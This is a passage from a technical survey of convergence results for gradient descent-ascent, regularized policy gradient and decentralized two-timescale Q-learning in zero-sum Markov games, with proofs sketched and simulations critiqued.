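The area enclosed by a small loop of starting points changes at the relative rate $\eta_x L - \eta_y\mu$. Player 1's update expands the area and player 2's shrinks it. For $\kappa > 1$, play converges exactly when the shrinking is stronger, that is, when $\eta_y/\eta_x > \kappa$. With discrete steps, Li and colleagues prove that GDA fails on this function at every ratio up to $\kappa$, whatever the step size. They also prove that a ratio of $2\kappa$ is enough for convergence near any strict local min-max point. The number of steps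 grows in proportion to the ratio, so a much higher ratio wastes steps.

This difficulty arises only if the payoff curves downward in player 1's policy. In a zero-sum Markov game, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, so player 1 cannot gain by deviating alone, and such curvature is impossible at an interior equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff also prove that if $f$ curves strictly upward in $x$ and strictly downward in $y$ at an equilibrium, GDA converges from nearby at any ratio. In games with strict curvature of this kind, a rate gap therefore matters only when play starts far from equilibrium, where cycles like Mourrat's can prevent convergence.

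### From any starting point, a ratio of order κ²

When play can start from any point, the required ratio rises from $\kappa$ to $\kappa^2$. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) considers functions $f$ whose gradients change at a rate of at most $\ell$ and that satisfy the PL condition in $y$ with constant $\mu$, so that $\kappa = \ell/\mu$. It places no condition on the shape of $f$ in $x$. The aim is to find a point where $\nabla\Phi$ has size at most $\varepsilon$.

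A ratio $\eta_y/\eta_x$ of order $\kappa^2$ is enough. Player 1 follows $\nabla_x f$ instead of $\nabla\Phi$, and the PL condition limits the difference to $\kappa\|\nabla_y f\|$. In one step, this error reduces player 1's progress on $\Phi$ by up to about $\eta_x\kappa^2\|\nabla_y f\|^2$, while player 2's step raises $f$ by about $\eta_y\|\nabla_y f\|^2$. Player 2's gain offsets the reduction if $\eta_y/\eta_x$ is at least of order $\kappa^2$.

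Ha shows that a smaller ratio can fail by building a game in which GDA gets stuck in a cycle. The construction starts from the bilinear function $\sqrt{2}\,u^\top a$, where player 1 chooses $u$ and player 2 chooses $a$, both vectors in the plane. Equal-rate GDA circles in this game. Subtracting $\|a\|^2$ gives player 2 a finite best response and makes $\Phi(u) = \tfrac12\|u\|^2$, but it also damps the cycle. Ha therefore gives player 2 two more variables $b$ and subtracts $\tfrac12\|R(a,b)\|^2$, where $R$ pushes player 2 along a circle at the speed that cancels the damping. Player 2 can always choose $b$ to make $R$ zero, so $\Phi$ stays the same, and Ha shows that the PL condition still holds. The game has an equilibrium at $u = 0$, but the cycle keeps $u$ away from it. This cycle attracts nearby play, unlike Mourrat's loops, so it survives discrete steps.

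Stretching player 2's coordinates by $\sqrt{\rho}$ relative to player 1's turns equal-rate GDA into GDA with ratio $\rho$, so this equal-rate cycle becomes a cycle at any ratio $\rho$. If the interaction between the players keeps strength $\ell$, player 2's curvature shrinks to order $\ell/\sqrt{\rho}$, and the rescaled game has a condition number of order $\sqrt{\rho}$. A game with condition number $\kappa$ can therefore make GDA cycle at any ratio up to a constant times $\kappa^2$. This happens with exact gradients, and $\nabla\Phi$ stays bounded away from zero at every step.

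When the ratio $\rho$ is above $\kappa^2$, GDA still converges, but more slowly as $\rho$ grows. GDA becomes unstable if player 2's learning rate exceeds order $1/\ell$, so player 1's is at most of order $1/(\rho\ell)$. Suppose $\Phi$ falls by a total of $\Delta$ along a slope of constant steepness $\varepsilon$. Each step lowers $\Phi$ by only about $\varepsilon^2/(\rho\ell)$, so the descent takes about $\rho\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

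Noise adds a second cost. When a noisy gradient displaces player 2, player 1 follows a misleading gradient until player 2 has adapted, and drifts away from its minimum. Measured in the sum of player 2's learning rates, player 2 adapts in a time of order $\kappa/\ell$, but player 1 takes a time of order $\rho/(\ell\kappa)$ to drift back. Let $S$ be the sum of player 2's learning rates over a run of $T$ steps, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient estimates. Ha shows that the average squared size of $\nabla\Phi$ is at least of the order of the larger of

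$$\frac{\rho\Delta}{S} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\kappa^4\ell\sigma^2 S}{\rho T}.$$

Larger learning rates reduce the first term and increase the second. The product of the two terms, $\kappa^4\ell\Delta\sigma^2/T$, contains neither $S$ nor $\rho$, so no choice of learning rates or ratio can bring both terms below the square root of this product. Reaching an average of $\varepsilon^2$ therefore takes at least on the order of $\kappa^4\ell\Delta\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ steps.

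The best ratio is thus of order $\kappa^2$. With $\ell$ and the initial gap $\Delta$ held constant, the cost of GDA is of order

$$\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2} + \kappa^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^{-4},$$

and Ha proves that upper and lower bounds match. At $\kappa = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two terms are $10^4$ and $10^8$, so noise dominates. The theorem covers every fixed ratio and every schedule of learning rates that never increase, but not schedules in which the rates sometimes rise or turn negative.

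These results do not carry over directly to the policy-gradient theorem. Ha's players can choose any real numbers, but policies are probabilities and must stay between 0 and 1. Ha's analysis also aims for a stationary point of $\Phi$ rather than an equilibrium. Most importantly, Markov games satisfy only the weaker gradient dominance condition. In matching pennies, $\mu$ is zero, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the rule gives no finite ratio. The bounds are also worst-case, so a smaller gap can work in practice. Li and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks with both learning rates at 0.001 and got good images on two standard datasets.

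### Moving the slow variable into player 1

Smoothed-AGDA (smoothed alternating GDA) avoids the $\kappa^2$ ratio by changing player 1's update. Player 1 keeps a second vector $z$, an anchor, and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta_x\big(\nabla_x f(x,y) + p\,(x-z)\big), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta_y\nabla_y f(x,y), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \beta\,(x-z).$$

Each variable's update uses the newest values of the other variables. *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (Yang, Orvieto and colleagues, 2021) analysed this method under the same one-sided PL condition, with $p = 2\ell$. With $\ell$ and $\Delta$ again held constant, the method's complexity compares with that of GDA as follows.

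| | Ratio of player 2's rate to player 1's | Steps, exact gradients | Steps, noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | order $\kappa^2$ | $\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2} + \kappa^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Smoothed-AGDA | constant | $\kappa\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa\varepsilon^{-2} + \kappa^2\sigma^2\varepsilon^{-4} + \kappa^5\sigma^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

The last term, which leaves out logarithms, comes from converting the output into a stationary point of $\Phi$. It matters little when $\varepsilon$ is small.

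A gap still remains. With exact gradients, Yang and colleagues set player 1's rate to $1/(3\ell)$ and player 2's to $1/(144\ell)$, so player 1 is the faster of the two. The slow variable is the anchor, which covers only about $1/(230{,}000\,\kappa)$ of its distance to $x$ in each step. While the anchor barely moves, the penalty makes player 1's problem strongly convex with a condition number of about 3, which may be why a constant ratio is enough. The players' roles still differ, because only player 1 keeps an anchor.

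### Regularized GDA for Markov games

A Markov game has no finite $\kappa$, but the players can add curvature to it through entropy regularization, which gives each player a bonus for randomizing, with weight $\tau$. The regularized game has a single equilibrium. A larger $\tau$ makes this equilibrium easier to find but moves it farther from the equilibrium of the original game. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) therefore shrink $\tau$ during learning in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. The players use softmax policies and take turns updating with exact gradients.

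Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed regularization weight $\tau$, both policies converge to the regularized equilibrium if play starts close enough, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. They need a gap between the learning rates of order $1/\tau^2$, which agrees with the $\kappa^2$ rule if $\kappa$ is of order $1/\tau$. In the version with shrinking regularization, the weight at step $k$ is of order $k^{-1/3}$, the fast player's rate stays constant, and the slow player's rate falls as $k^{-2/3}$. The error in the original game then falls as $k^{-1/3}$. This bound applies to the current policies, not to an average over the run.

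Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps and a final gap between the learning rates of about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Without regularization, the slow player in matching pennies also needs a gap of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The episode bound of Daskalakis and colleagues is much larger, of order $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$, but it includes the episodes needed to estimate gradients from play, a problem Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

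The convergence theorem for shrinking $\tau$ does not guarantee that the fast player's policy is hard to exploit. It bounds only the slow player's error and the fast player's regret against the slow player's current policy. In matching pennies, both are zero when the slow player mixes evenly and the fast player always chooses heads, even though the fast player's policy is then easy to exploit. The version with fixed $\tau$ avoids this problem because the fast player has only one best response in the regularized game.

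Both versions also assume that the regularized equilibrium gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, however small $\tau$ becomes. This assumption holds in matching pennies but not in games where some action is always a mistake. Zeng and colleagues call it restrictive and suspect that only their proof needs it. Their method still converged in a small game whose equilibrium is deterministic. In a two-state game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the regularized method oscillated at first and settled after about 10,000 steps, while the current policies of plain GDA kept oscillating.

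### Nested and alternating updates in convex Markov games

Regularization also works for objectives that are not sums of rewards. In a convex Markov game, a player's objective can be any concave function of its occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time the player spends on each state-action pair. The objective is generally not concave in the policy. Methods such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action, do not apply because the objective does not split into rewards for single steps.

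In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) prove that policy gradient methods find an approximate equilibrium in the two-player zero-sum case. They subtract $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\lambda_2\|^2$ from player 2's objective, where $\lambda_2$ is player 2's occupancy measure and $\mu$ is of order $\varepsilon$. Player 2 then has a single best response, which changes at a bounded rate as player 1's policy changes. With the penalty, player 2's objective also satisfies a version of the PL condition for constrained policies. Player 1 cannot estimate the penalty's gradient without knowing player 2's policy, so it ignores the penalty, which introduces an error of order $\mu$. This keeps the learning independent, although the players still need different roles.

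Kalogiannis and colleagues analyse two update schemes, and both assume that every state has a positive starting probability.

- **Nested updates.** Player 2 takes many gradient steps for each step of player 1. The method needs order $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$ iterations. In their general min-max theorem, the ratio between the learning rates is of order $\kappa$, because player 2's extra steps provide the rest of the separation.
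- **Alternating updates.** The players take one step each, in turn, with a ratio of order $\kappa^2$. The method needs order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ iterations.

The second bound follows from the complexity $\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ if $\kappa$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. This order for $\kappa$ is plausible because the penalty's weight is of order $\varepsilon$ and the conversion to the PL condition squares it. The ratio between the learning rates is then of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, close to the $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ of Daskalakis and colleagues.

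However, each iteration in the general theorem for alternating updates uses a batch of order $\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient samples, which is $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for this $\kappa$. The total would be at least $\varepsilon^{-12}$ episodes, hardly better than $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$. The main improvements are that the theorem covers a wider class of games and that its output is an approximate equilibrium, so the fast player gets a guarantee too. But the guarantee is for the best pair of policies from the run, which the players would have to identify. If the objectives already have strong curvature in both occupancy measures, the number of iterations falls to order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

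Kalogiannis and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.1, for both players in their experiments. The game was repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra, useless action, and each player remembered the previous round. Over 100 random starts, the amount the players could gain by deviating fell to a small positive level that depended on the weight of the penalty. Taking more steps for player 2 per step of player 1 made the decrease steadier, but even the alternating method made progress with equal learning rates.

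## Sayin and colleagues: two learning rates inside each player

In Sayin and colleagues' decentralized Q-learning, each player uses two different learning rates, and both players use the same rule with the same pair of rates. The method is value-based, so each player estimates how much reward its actions bring and computes its policy directly from these estimates. It has no policy parameters to update by gradient steps.

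The players learn while playing a discounted zero-sum Markov game that never stops or restarts. Each player tries to maximize its own reward.

### The learning rule

For every state $s$, a player stores a visit count, a value estimate $\hat V(s)$, and a local Q-estimate $\hat q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions. The local Q-estimate approximates the player's expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the opponent's actions there. A full table $Q(s,a,b)$ would require the opponent's action $b$, which the player never observes.

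Suppose the player took action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, received reward $r$, and now observes the next state $s'$. It then does the following:

1. It updates the local Q-estimate for the action it took:
$$\hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \min\Big\{1, \frac{\alpha_c}{\pi(a \mid s)}\Big\}\big(r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat q(s,a)\big).$$
2. It adds one to its visit count for $s'$.
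3. It draws its next action from the softmax policy
$$\pi(a' \mid s') = \frac{\exp\big(\hat q(s',a')/\tau_c\big)}{\sum_{a''}\exp\big(\hat q(s',a'')/\tau_c\big)}.$$
4. It updates the value estimate for $s'$:
$$\hat V(s') \leftarrow \hat V(s') + \beta_c\Big(\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat q(s',a') - \hat V(s')\Big).$$

The learning rates $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ and the temperature $\tau_c$ depend on $c$, the number of visits so far to the state whose estimate or policy they affect. The rate $\beta_c$ shrinks faster than $\alpha_c$, so the value estimates are the slow variables.

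The division by $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the first step compensates for actions that the player rarely takes. If $\alpha_c = 0.05$ and the player chooses one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, it moves the first estimate about 0.056 of the way to its target when it takes the first action, and the second estimate 0.5 of the way when it takes the second. The expected step per visit is 0.05 for both actions. Without the division, the estimate for the rare action would lag far behind the other. The cap at 1 keeps the estimates bounded. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, every discounted total lies between $-D$ and $D$, where $D = R/(1-\gamma)$, and an estimate that starts within this range never leaves it.

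The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the player favours the action with the higher estimate. If two actions have estimates 0.2 and −0.2, the player takes the better one with probability 0.60 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.98 at $\tau = 0.1$. The softmax is a smoothed best response because it maximizes the expected estimate plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy.

### Why identical players do not circle

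In matching pennies, two players who take gradient steps at equal rates circle the equilibrium, but two players who use this rule do not. With only one state and $\gamma = 0$, the value estimates have no effect. As before, let $u$ and $v$ be each player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails. Player 1 wins when the pennies differ, so its average reward is $-v$ for heads and $v$ for tails. Let $d_1$ be player 1's estimate for heads minus its estimate for tails, and let $d_2$ be the same for player 2. With the noise averaged out, the updates approach the continuous motion

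$$\frac{dd_1}{dt} = -2v - d_1, \qquad \frac{dd_2}{dt} = 2u - d_2,$$

where the softmax gives $u = \tanh(d_1/2\tau)$ and $v = \tanh(d_2/2\tau)$. Near the equilibrium, $2u \approx d_1/\tau$ and $2v \approx d_2/\tau$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(d_1^2 + d_2^2\big) \approx 2d_1\Big(-\frac{d_2}{\tau} - d_1\Big) + 2d_2\Big(\frac{d_1}{\tau} - d_2\Big) = -2\big(d_1^2 + d_2^2\big).$$

The terms with $1/\tau$ produce the circling motion of gradient descent-ascent, and they cancel. The terms $-d_1$ and $-d_2$ pull play inwards. They arise because a Q-update moves an estimate towards recent rewards, so the weight on old rewards decays, whereas gradient steps add up without decay.

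With discrete steps, the learning rate must also be small enough. A step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2/\tau^2$, and this factor is below 1 only if $\alpha < 2\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.02. If the temperature falls towards zero, the learning rate has to fall faster.

### Why the value estimates change slowly

With several states, the players in effect play a matrix game at each state, called a stage game. Player $i$'s payoffs $Q_i(s,a,b)$ have the same form as in Shapley's argument, with the player's own estimates $\hat V_i$ in place of the guessed state values. The player never computes this payoff table, but the targets $r + \gamma\hat V(s')$ in its first update are samples from it. The stage game at a state changes whenever the value estimates of its possible next states change, and those estimates depend on how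 both players behave there. Because $\hat V$ changes more slowly than $\hat q$, the stage game stays nearly fixed while the local Q-estimates adjust to the opponent's current policy. Learning at each state then resembles repeated play of one matrix game, for which convergence proofs already existed.

The two learning rates need not be far apart at any particular time. Sayin and colleagues use $\alpha_c = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_c = c^{-1}$ in their simulations, so the ratio $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ is $c^{-0.1}$. After a million visits to a state, the step size for the value estimate is still about a quarter of that for the local Q-estimates. The ratio goes to zero as $c$ grows, and the proof depends on this.

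### Earlier methods that needed more information

The rule for the local Q-estimates comes from individual Q-learning, which David Leslie and E. J. Collins published in 2005 for matrix games. It already combined softmax policies with division by the action's probability. Leslie and Collins proved that it converges in zero-sum matrix games by relating it to smoothed best-response dynamics, according to *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

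In best-response dynamics, each player continuously shifts its policy towards a best response to the opponent's current policy. Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, extended these dynamics to Markov games and proved that they converge to the set of equilibria. The players share one slowly changing estimate of each state's value, so every stage game is zero-sum from the start. But they must observe each other's mixed policies and jointly maintain the estimate. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) allows more general update rates and also proves convergence in cooperative games.

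Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, removed the shared estimate. George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a learning rule for repeated matrix games. Each player assumes that the opponent has a fixed mixed policy, estimates it from the frequencies of past actions, and plays a best response to the estimate. If player 2's opponent in matching pennies has played heads in 7 of 10 rounds, player 2 plays heads. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games.

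In the version for Markov games, each player forms a belief about the opponent's policy at every state and, more slowly, updates its own table $\hat Q(s,a,b)$. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar proved that the beliefs converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 if play visits every state infinitely often. A player that doesn't know the rewards or transitions can learn its table from samples if it acts at random with a small probability. Each player's possible gain from deviating is then eventually at most proportional to that probability. The result extends to rewards that are only nearly zero-sum. If the two players' rewards always sum to between $-d$ and $d$, the eventual error in the tables is at most $d(1+\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\gamma)^2)$, about $17d$ at $\gamma = 0.6$.

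| Method | What a player observes of its opponent | Fast variable | Slow variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Q-learning (matrix games only) | Nothing | Local Q-estimates | None |
| Leslie and colleagues | Its mixed policy | Policies | Values that both players share |
| Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar | Its actions | Beliefs about the opponent's policy | Each player's own table $\hat Q(s,a,b)$ |
| Decentralized Q-learning | Nothing | Local Q-estimates | Each player's own value estimates |

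### The theorem and its assumptions

The learning rates $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ must fall to zero, but each must have an infinite sum. The usual condition for two timescales, that $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ goes to zero, is not quite enough, because play may visit some states more often than others. A state with few visits still has a large $\beta$, so its "slow" value estimate could change faster than the "fast" estimates of a state with many visits. Sayin and colleagues therefore require the ratio of the first state's $\beta$ to the second state's $\alpha$ to go to zero even when the first state has had only a fixed fraction of the second state's visits. Rates of $c^{-\rho_\alpha}$ and $c^{-\rho_\beta}$ satisfy this if $0.5 < \rho_\alpha < \rho_\beta \le 1$.

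The theorem has two forms, and both hold with probability 1.

| | Temperature falls to $\varepsilon > 0$ | Temperature falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | From any state, at least one sequence of actions can lead to any other state | From any state, every sequence of actions can lead to any other state |
| Value estimates | End within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium values | Converge to the equilibrium values |
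| Weighted-average policies | End at an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ | Converge to equilibrium |

"Can lead" means with positive probability within a bounded number of steps. The two reachability conditions differ because of exploration. While the temperature stays above $\varepsilon$, every action keeps a probability of at least $e^{-2D/\varepsilon}$ divided by the number of actions, so the players eventually try any sequence of actions that leads to a given state. If the temperature falls to zero, a player may stop playing the only action that leads to some state. Its estimate for that state would then never improve, even though a wrong estimate could be why the player avoids it. The stronger condition prevents this by requiring every state to be reachable whatever the players do.

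The temperature must also fall very slowly, roughly as $1/\log c$. Otherwise some actions become so rare that dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ produces huge steps.

The error bound for the value estimates in the first form is $\varepsilon\,\xi\,g(\gamma)$. Here $\xi$ is the logarithm of the number of action pairs, taken at the state where it is largest, and

$$g(\gamma) = \frac{2+\lambda-\lambda\gamma}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(1-\gamma)}$$

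for a constant $\lambda$ between 1 and $1/\gamma$ that comes from the proof. With $\lambda$ close to 1, $g$ is about 15 at $\gamma = 0.6$ and about 210 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The policies in the theorem are weighted averages of the policies played. At each visit to $s$, the average moves a fraction $\alpha_c$ of the way towards the current policy, so recent policies count more. With $\alpha_c = c^{-0.9}$, the average after a million visits covers roughly the last 250,000. Averaging policies state by state can produce a bad policy in a Markov game, but here the value estimates have settled by then, so each stage game is nearly a fixed matrix game, where averaging does not cause this problem.

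The theorem does not cover the players' current policies, which are very sensitive to the estimates at low temperatures. If $\tau = 0.0002$ and the estimates for two equally good actions differ by 0.001, the player chooses the action with the higher estimate with probability 0.993.

The theorem also does not bound how long learning takes. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues later proved a finite-time bound for a related method. Unlike the polynomial bound of Daskalakis and colleagues, the theorem of Sayin and colleagues covers both players and relies on reachability instead of restarts.

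### How the proof works

The proof first treats each state separately. Between two visits to $s$, the value estimates of all states change by an amount that becomes negligible relative to $\alpha_c$. Over the fast timescale, the payoff tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ at $s$ are therefore constant, and the local Q-estimates follow the differential equation

$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = Q_1\pi_2 - q_1, \qquad \frac{dq_2}{dt} = Q_2\pi_1 - q_2,$$

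where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the softmax policies for $q_1$ and $q_2$. The term $Q_1\pi_2$ lists player 1's expected payoff for each of its actions against $\pi_2$.

The two tables need not sum to zero, even though the rewards do, because each player keeps its own value estimates and both may be too optimistic. If player 1 values the next state at 2 and player 2 values it at 1, the stage game looks like one that both can win. Existing proofs for zero-sum matrix games do not cover this case, and no uncoupled learning rule converges to equilibrium in every general-sum game. Let $m$ be the largest absolute value of $Q_1(a,b) + Q_2(a,b)$ over all action pairs.

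Convergence at a single state depends on a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that keeps falling along every path until it reaches zero. Its main ingredient is the sum of the two players' smoothed best-response values,

$$W = \sum_{i=1,2}\max_{\mu}\big\{\mu\cdot q_i + \tau H(\mu)\big\},$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The maximum is at the softmax policy $\pi_i$, and a small shift in the maximizer has no first-order effect, so

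$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \sum_i \pi_i\cdot\frac{dq_i}{dt} = \sum_i \pi_i\cdot Q_i\pi_{-i} - \sum_i \pi_i\cdot q_i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the opponent's policy. The first sum is the average of $Q_1 + Q_2$ under the current policies, so it is at most $m$. The second sum is $W$ minus $\tau$ times the two entropies, which add up to at most the logarithm of the number of action pairs, $\log(AB)$. Therefore

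$$\frac{dW}{dt} \le -W + \zeta, \qquad \zeta = m + \tau\log(AB).$$

$W$ falls towards $\zeta$ or below, and any excess over $\zeta$ shrinks exponentially. The first part of the Lyapunov function is the amount by which $W$ exceeds $\lambda\zeta$, where $\lambda > 1$ provides a margin. The second part is the squared distance between $q_i$ and the payoffs that player $i$ would expect against the opponent's weighted-average policy. This distance also shrinks exponentially, so the local Q-estimates end up consistent with some policy that the opponent could be playing.

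In the zero-sum case with zero temperature and consistent estimates, $W$ is the duality gap of the average policies in the stage game and $\zeta$ is zero, so the bound implies that the gap falls to zero. Christopher Harris used this function in 1998 to prove that best-response dynamics converge in zero-sum matrix games, as Ozdaglar and colleagues explain.

The proof then turns to the slow value estimates. Let $\bar V(s) = \hat V_1(s) + \hat V_2(s)$, which is zero if the players agree on what the state is worth. The rewards cancel in $Q_1 + Q_2$, leaving only the discounted average of $\bar V$ over next states, so $m \le \gamma\max_s|\bar V(s)|$. Each update moves $\bar V(s)$ towards a target, $\sum_i\pi_i\cdot q_i$. Up to errors that vanish, the size of this target is at most

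$$\lambda\gamma\max_{s'}|\bar V(s')| + \lambda\tau\log(AB).$$

Because $\lambda\gamma < 1$, the disagreement shrinks until only a term proportional to the temperature remains. At $\gamma = 0.6$ with $\lambda$ close to 1, a maximum disagreement of 1 gives targets of at most about 0.6, then 0.36, and so on. The games the players perceive therefore become zero-sum, or nearly so.

Once that happens, each player's average Q-estimate at a state is close to the minimax value of that state's stage game. The value updates then approximate Shapley's iteration, which converges to the equilibrium values.

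### Simulations

Sayin and colleagues tested the method on two random games, each with 5 states, 3 actions per player at each state and $\gamma = 0.6$, using the rates $c^{-0.9}$ and $c^{-1}$. One game satisfied the weaker reachability condition and the other satisfied the stronger one. Over 20 runs, the value estimates approached the equilibrium values in both games, and the variation between runs decreased.

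In the first game, the temperature started at 45,000, which makes play almost uniformly random, and fell towards $\varepsilon = 0.0002$. At that final temperature, the theorem allows an eventual error of about 0.007, where values lie between −2.5 and 2.5. But the proof relies on each action having a minimum probability to ensure exploration, and at that temperature the minimum is below $10^{-10{,}000}$, so no simulation can reach the limit in which the guarantee holds.

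In the second game, the temperature started at 0.07 and was supposed to fall to zero. With the published settings, it is still about 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and halving it would take about $10^{98}$ visits. The temperature was therefore effectively constant, and the theorem would allow an error of about 2.2 in that case. The actual error was much smaller, which suggests that the bound is loose. The simulation provides little evidence about the effect of a vanishing temperature.

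The rewards in these games were also very uneven, because Sayin and colleagues multiplied the random rewards in state $s$ by $e^{s^2}$ before rescaling them. This makes rewards in state 5 about 8,000 times larger than in state 4, so nearly all that the players can win or lose is in one state. A larger test with 20 states, 10 actions and $\gamma = 0.5$ did not use this weighting, and there too the value estimates converged and the two players' estimates came to sum to about zero. Sayin and colleagues report value estimates but do not report how much an opponent could gain against the learned policies.

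### Rationality

A learning rule is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the opponent's policy converges. It is convergent if it reaches an equilibrium when all players use it. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed in 2001 that a good multi-agent method should be both.

Michael Littman's 1994 minimax-Q algorithm converges but is not rational. It computes the safest policy for a zero-sum game and plays it whatever the opponent does. If the opponent in matching pennies played heads 90% of the time, player 2 would still mix evenly and win nothing on average. A rational learner would learn to play heads and win an average of 0.8 pennies a round.

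Decentralized Q-learning is rational under the theorem's assumptions if the opponent's limiting policy gives every action a positive probability. The proof treats the settled opponent as part of the environment and adds a dummy opponent with only one action, so the theorem applies. The result is exact if the temperature falls to zero and approximate if it stops at $\varepsilon$.

### Players with different learning rates

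The theorem assumes that both players use the same sequences $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$, but players who have never communicated might choose different ones. Sayin and Cetiner (2021), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, examined this case for the fictitious play version, in which players observe each other's actions and know their own rewards and the transition probabilities.

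Let $d_\alpha$ be the limit of the slower player's fast rate divided by the other player's fast rate, and let $d_\beta$ be the same for the slow rates. Both ratios lie between 0 and 1, and both are 1 for identical players. Sayin and Cetiner prove that the beliefs converge to an equilibrium if

$$\gamma < d_\alpha d_\beta.$$

In the proof for identical players, the disagreement between the value estimates shrinks because $\lambda\gamma < 1$. Different fast rates weaken the bound on the targets by a factor of $1/d_\alpha$, and different slow rates by a factor of $1/d_\beta$. The disagreement still shrinks if $\lambda\gamma/(d_\alpha d_\beta) < 1$, and some $\lambda > 1$ satisfies this exactly when $\gamma < d_\alpha d_\beta$. The theorem of Sayin and colleagues also allows equality, but the proof needs the strict inequality.

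Their numerical example is a game with three states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.8$. There $d_\alpha = 0.9$ and $d_\beta = 0.95$, so the discount factor must be below 0.855, and the value estimates converged to the equilibrium values. The condition is strict for long games. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the product of the two ratios must exceed 0.99, so the players' rates must agree to within about 1%. If one player learns twice as fast as the other in both estimates, the result covers only $\gamma < 0.25$. The condition is sufficient for convergence, but Sayin and Cetiner do not prove that learning fails without it.

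The rate gap that Daskalakis and colleagues need between players would make $d_\alpha$ and $d_\beta$ so small that almost no games would satisfy the condition. In a repeated matrix game, where $\gamma = 0$, fictitious play converges for any nonzero ratio.

In *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023) extend the result to players who differ in more than their rates. One player may see the opponent's actions while the other does not, or one may know the game's rewards and transitions while the other learns from samples. They prove that any such combination converges to equilibrium, or near it if the players experiment, when the discount factor is small enough and play can move between all states.

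## Convergence of the current policies with identical learners

The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues bounds only the slow player's error, averaged over a run. They left open whether two players using the same learning rule can both reach equilibrium with their current policies. For von Neumann's ratio game, $V(x,y) = x^\top R y / x^\top S y$, where $R$ holds the rewards and $S$ the stopping probabilities, they asked whether the current policies converge for every fixed lower bound $\zeta > 0$ on the stopping probability when both players know their exact gradients and use the extragradient method with the same constant learning rate. A similar result for all Markov games would give a strongly independent form of policy gradient, because neither player would have to agree to learn slowly.

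### The extragradient method

In each extragradient update, both players take a trial gradient step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and apply those gradients to their original policies:

$$x' = \mathcal{P}\big(x - \eta\nabla_x V(x,y)\big), \qquad y' = \mathcal{P}\big(y + \eta\nabla_y V(x,y)\big),$$
$$x \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(x - \eta\nabla_x V(x',y')\big), \qquad y \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(y + \eta\nabla_y V(x',y')\big).$$

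In matching pennies, with payoff $uv$, the two steps combine to

$$u \leftarrow (1-\eta^2)u - \eta v, \qquad v \leftarrow (1-\eta^2)v + \eta u.$$

This is GDA with an added pull towards zero. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 27% in each full turn around the equilibrium, whereas it grows by about 37% under GDA.

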